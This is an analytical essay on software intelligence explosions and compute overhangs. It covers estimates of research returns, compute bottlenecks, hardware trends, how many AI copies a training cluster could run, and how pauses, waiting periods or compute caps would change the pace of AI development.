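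Forethought expresses this with the *r* from the discussion of Shulman's formula. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Progress speeds up only if *r* is above 1, because otherwise the growing research workforce doesn't outpace the growing difficulty of the research. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, which is 35% longer at an *r* of 0.7. Progress can still be fast while it is slowing down. If the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, even at that *r*.

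The research group Epoch estimated *r* from the growth of several fields. Its central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields range from 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems to 0.8 for chess, with linear programming at 1.1. Software improved chess programs more than hardware did, but by this estimate a self-improving chess program's progress would slow down. The vision estimate uses the number of researchers as a proxy for research effort. It also measures the efficiency of training, whereas the number of AI copies depends on the efficiency of running them.

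Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adds estimates of the size of the initial boost and the distance to the limits of software. In its scenario, 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast replace each human researcher, which multiplies labour by 900. Computing power for experiments stays fixed, so software progress becomes only about 8 times as fast in the median estimate, with a range from 2 to 32. The median corresponds to a λ of about 0.3. Estimates of *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and *r* falls as software approaches its limits, which lie 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

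Drawing values at random from these ranges gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about 20% for more than ten years. A year of progress means a recent year's gains from software and computing power together. Since Forethought attributes half of those gains to software, three years of progress require six years' worth of software improvement. These odds suggest a slower explosion than the days or weeks Bostrom found plausible. But the estimates of software's limits are largely guesswork, and Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers.

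### Diminishing returns, experiments and ceilings

Diminishing returns to research, one of Thorstad's main reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion, don't rule one out on their own. In both cases of the toy model, each doubling is harder than the last, yet one case still leads to an explosion. Thorstad's argument works only if difficulty rises faster than the supply of AI researchers, and Epoch's estimates differ on whether it does.

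His other argument, that intelligence grows less than in proportion to hardware, depends on how one measures intelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, illustrates the problem with chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Elo is a logarithmic measure of strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

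A fixed stock of chips also limits experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far extra labour can make up for that, using the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, σ. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs uses about σ% more computing per researcher. A high σ means that one input easily replaces the other, while a σ of zero means that extra researchers are useless without extra computing.

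In their model the quality of algorithms, *A*, improves according to

d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^φ *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ.

*K* is the computing power for research and *L* is research labour, which grows with *A* because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. *F* combines the two with elasticity σ, and *θ* is a constant. As algorithms improve, proportional improvements get easier to find if φ is above 1 and harder if it is below 1. When σ is 1, γ is the weight of computing in *F*.

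| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | Role of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | Fixed computing puts a ceiling on research effort |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | Extra labour always helps, but by less than it would alone |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Labour can replace computing |

For φ below 1, the last condition is equivalent to *r* = λ/(1 − φ) being above 1. The first condition is much harder to meet. If φ were above 1, even a constant number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. Forethought assumes a σ of exactly 1 for its 60% and 20% figures.

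Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models. Because those models had grown, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

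The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu assumed, from a single report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments for the whole decade, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain. Another way of pricing computing lowers it to 0.89, and data from 2020 onwards give 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67. Either result leaves room for doubt about whether the true value is above or below 1.

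A low σ would weaken the 2010 argument less than it would weaken the case for a software intelligence explosion. An owner with a large hardware surplus can run copies of the AI on some of the chips and experiments on the rest, and in the model doubling both inputs doubles research effort. The initial burst could therefore still be large, unless research required large experiments and models had grown along with the hardware, in which case even the surplus would be enough for only a few such experiments. The burst would fade once the copies kept multiplying while the number of chips stayed fixed.

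Ord adds that an explosion can hit several ceilings long before it reaches the limits of intelligence. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have limits well below what physics allows. AI may also lack the data to learn certain skills, especially where people have never put the necessary knowledge into words. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

Ord considers a minimum "generation time" particularly likely. Generation time is how long an AI needs to produce one improvement and start using it, and it ranges from seconds for changes to the software around a model to decades for new ways of making chips. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Otherwise, Ord expects growth to accelerate, settle into a faster exponential and then level off. Measuring an *r* above 1 for a while would not show which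 of these will happen, because the later course of growth depends on how returns and generation times change.

In the toy model, a minimum of one month per round would take effect after the third doubling, less than five months in. If each later round still doubled efficiency, the model would no longer reach infinity at eight months, but software would improve about 4,000-fold over the following year. Ord himself warns that even without an explosion, a constant tenfold speedup would produce a decade of progress every year.

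## What computing trends since 2010 show

Since 2010, developers have increased their use of computing much faster than computers have become cheaper, and by 2026 they were competing for chips. If AI had been software-limited over this period, computing power should have accumulated while developers looked for the right algorithms. The first growth rate below comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and the others from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics updated in November 2026.

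| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train the most notable AI models | 4.1-fold | since 2010 |
| Computing used to train leading language models | 5-fold | since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5-fold | recent years |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49-fold | since 2023 |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |

Higher spending explains most of the growth in the computing used for training. If that computing grows fivefold a year and its cost grows 3.5-fold, spending accounts for 78% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from each dollar buying about 1.4 times as much computing as a year earlier. Chips' performance per dollar barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

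Growth of 4.1-fold a year amounts to about 1.6 billionfold over fifteen years. In 2010 Sandberg counted a billionfold gain in hardware capacity over forty years. Better chips explain little of the later rise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts their historical improvement in performance per dollar at about 30% a year, or fiftyfold in fifteen years. Most of the rest came from bigger budgets, and some came from longer training runs. A wealthy company in 2010 could therefore have bought far more computing than any AI project was using, and developers have been using up that surplus since.

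By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Roughly 16 million of these were running. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) used less than half of them. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. If those two could take over every other AI chip in the world, their computing power would grow five- to sevenfold. That overhang is small compared with the thousandfold surplus in the earlier example of a twenty-year software delay.

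The other chips are also in use, for work such as recommending posts and advertisements, running freely available models and generating video. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that software developers who hit limits on their use of AI services suspected a shortage of computing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold, though the demand figure relies on rough proxies such as Google's traffic.

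The leading AI developers may soon have little room left to grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with a fifth of that computing and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world builds chips and data centres. The world already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on building them.

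An overhang is still possible when chips are scarce. Scarcity means that today's software has a profitable use for every chip, but much better software might do the same work on a small fraction of them, just as later chess programs matched Deep Blue with far less hardware. How quickly such a surplus could appear depends on how fast software improves.

### How much of the progress came from software

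*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that software efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer would need a sixth of the computing to match last year's model. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, this makes effective compute grow about thirtyfold a year. Software contributes slightly more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

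Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

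Yet Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers need computing to find better algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, before a company trains the model it will release, it runs experiments at many scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Much of the progress credited to software therefore also depended on hardware.

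A controlled experiment found much slower software progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each year, and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. With a budget of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. Sixfold annual gains would have multiplied to more than 46,000-fold over the same period.

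The experiment used tiny training runs and left out companies' secret methods and anything developers do after a model has learned from text. Scale could also explain part of the gap, since some algorithms help little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. He thinks this weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion only slightly, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. It is a bigger problem for deciding whether AI is hardware-limited or software-limited, because if an algorithm is worth using only on large computers, nobody can say whether the algorithm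 or the hardware came last.

In November 2026 OpenAI published its own measurements of the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. More computing, better data and better algorithms all lower the loss, so the acceleration alone doesn't show how much was due to hardware and how much to software.

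Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effects of later training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for successful answers.

### Training a model and running it

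Sandberg thought that if hardware were the limit on AI, the first AI would leave little spare computing power for copies. But he counted only the hardware needed to run it. Developers today also need hardware to train an AI, and as Forethought pointed out, the same chips can then run many copies.

Suppose a developer uses 10^26 operations to train a model over 100 days. There are 8.64 million seconds in that period, so its chips perform about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second. Suppose also that the model has 10^11 active parameters, meaning those it uses for each token. Running it takes about two operations per active parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. A copy that processes 10 tokens a second then needs

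2 × 10^11 × 10 = 2 × 10^12 operations a second,

and the training chips could run about 5.8 million copies. In the earlier example, where computing doubled in price-performance every two years, software would have had to arrive 45 years late to leave room for that many.

The result does not depend on the size of the model as such. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, three times as many as running. If the developer trains on *D* tokens over *t* seconds and each copy handles *v* tokens a second, the number of copies is

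6*PD*/(2*Pvt*) = 3*D*/(*vt*),

where *P*, the number of active parameters, cancels out. There is room for many copies because a model learns from far more text than one copy could read or write in the same 100 days. An AI that learned from as little experience as a human being would leave much less spare hardware.

The figure of 5.8 million overstates how many copies could do useful work, because chips spend much of their time moving data from memory and every copy needs memory for the text it is working on. Epoch AI estimated that the world's Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, on requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, more typical of an AI working through a large body of code, the estimate was 500 million. Part of this fortyfold drop comes from reading sixteen times as much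 input. If the number of copies in the example fell by the same factor, about 145,000 would remain, closer to Forethought's estimate of hundreds of thousands. Newer chips ease the problem. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Ten tokens a second may also be too slow for a researcher who reasons at length before answering. The models in Chan and colleagues' test produced about 500,000 tokens in a working day, or 17 a second. At that rate, the 5.8 million copies would fall to 3.3 million, even without the memory problem. Harder tasks could need many times more tokens.

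Paying customers and research experiments would compete with the copies for chips. But a developer owns or rents many more chips than one training run needs. At typical efficiency, about 30,000 H100s could complete the run in the example, and OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The number of copies a developer ran would depend mainly on how much other work it was willing to give up.

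Sandberg's scarcity could return mainly through the cost of each copy. Developers can often improve a model's performance by letting it reason longer, so the first AI to reach human level might be very expensive per task. Spending inside OpenAI gives some idea of what AI labour costs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, put the median researcher's use of AI at more than $600 a day. A November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put it at $2,400 at list prices. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, as much as a well-paid human researcher might earn. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

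Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that this use, valued at list prices, has recently been growing very fast. This shows that weaker AI is already using hardware that might otherwise have been idle when a human-level AI arrived. The total does not give the price of one artificial researcher, because it covers many agents working at once and list prices can be well above the cost of running the chips.

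An expensive first copy might not stay expensive for long. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the same budget would buy twice as many copies every four or five months. This doubling is about twice as fast as in Tadepalli's central estimate for research tasks, which are harder than test questions.

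### Pauses and the training overhang

In debates about slowing AI down, "compute overhang" often refers to the size of the next training run instead of the number of copies of a finished AI. Andy Jones used the idea in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. GPT-3's computing cost an estimated $5 million, while the largest technology companies spent tens of billions of dollars a year on research and equipment. Jones worried that they would start projects a hundred times as large within months. In *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman urged people to say which situation they meant instead of using the phrase.

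Jones was right that training compute had room to grow, but the growth took longer than expected. When compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years. Developers needed chips and buildings as well as money, and even now a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Developers used up the training overhang over several rounds of larger models, and people could study each round before the next arrived.

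Some opponents of a pause in AI development fear that it would create a new training overhang, which would be released all at once when the pause ended. Suppose that governments stop companies from training larger models for two years, but the companies keep buying chips and building data centres at the usual pace. The first training run after the pause could then use 25 times as much computing as the last one before it. If software efficiency also kept improving sixfold a year, effective compute would jump 900-fold. People would have had no chance to learn from the models in between, so a flaw that a slightly stronger model would have revealed might first appear in a far stronger one.

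The jump would only bring AI to the level it would have reached without a pause. Society would still have gained two years to study existing models, prepare defences or negotiate. The argument against a pause is therefore stronger the more safety researchers need to learn from new generations of AI rather than from the models they already have.

The size of the jump also depends on what the pause stops. If training budgets stayed flat and only chips improved, the first run after two years could be about 2.2 times as large, not 25 times. Companies might order fewer chips if they could not train bigger models, although customers' demand for existing AI would sustain many orders. Researchers could not easily develop algorithms that help only in larger runs. Governments could also let training runs grow in steps after the pause, if they could enforce the limits.

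Algorithms are harder to control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies commit not to push pretraining loss below a common limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods. Those methods would create a software overhang, which could build up even if nobody added a chip.

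In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks but continued its smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). In the model, Anthropic makes up more than nine tenths of the lost time. This supports the view that progress can build up while only training is paused. It is not evidence that a pause makes dangerous AI arrive earlier. Six weeks of growth at the rates above would increase effective compute only about 1.5-fold, so the case is weak evidence about a pause lasting years.

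Restrictions on research have a larger effect in the same group's models. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop its successors. Lifland estimates that if this practice continued throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found with the project's latest takeoff model that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays add up because researchers must wait before using each new model to speed up their work, but they remain fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

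Another proposal would limit the share of computing that companies devote to making AI more capable. The worked example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) cuts that share from 66% to 20% and gives 51% to serving customers. The chips would stay in use and keep earning money, which could pay for more of them. But if the limit ended suddenly, a company could more than triple the computing it uses to make AI more capable without buying any new chips.
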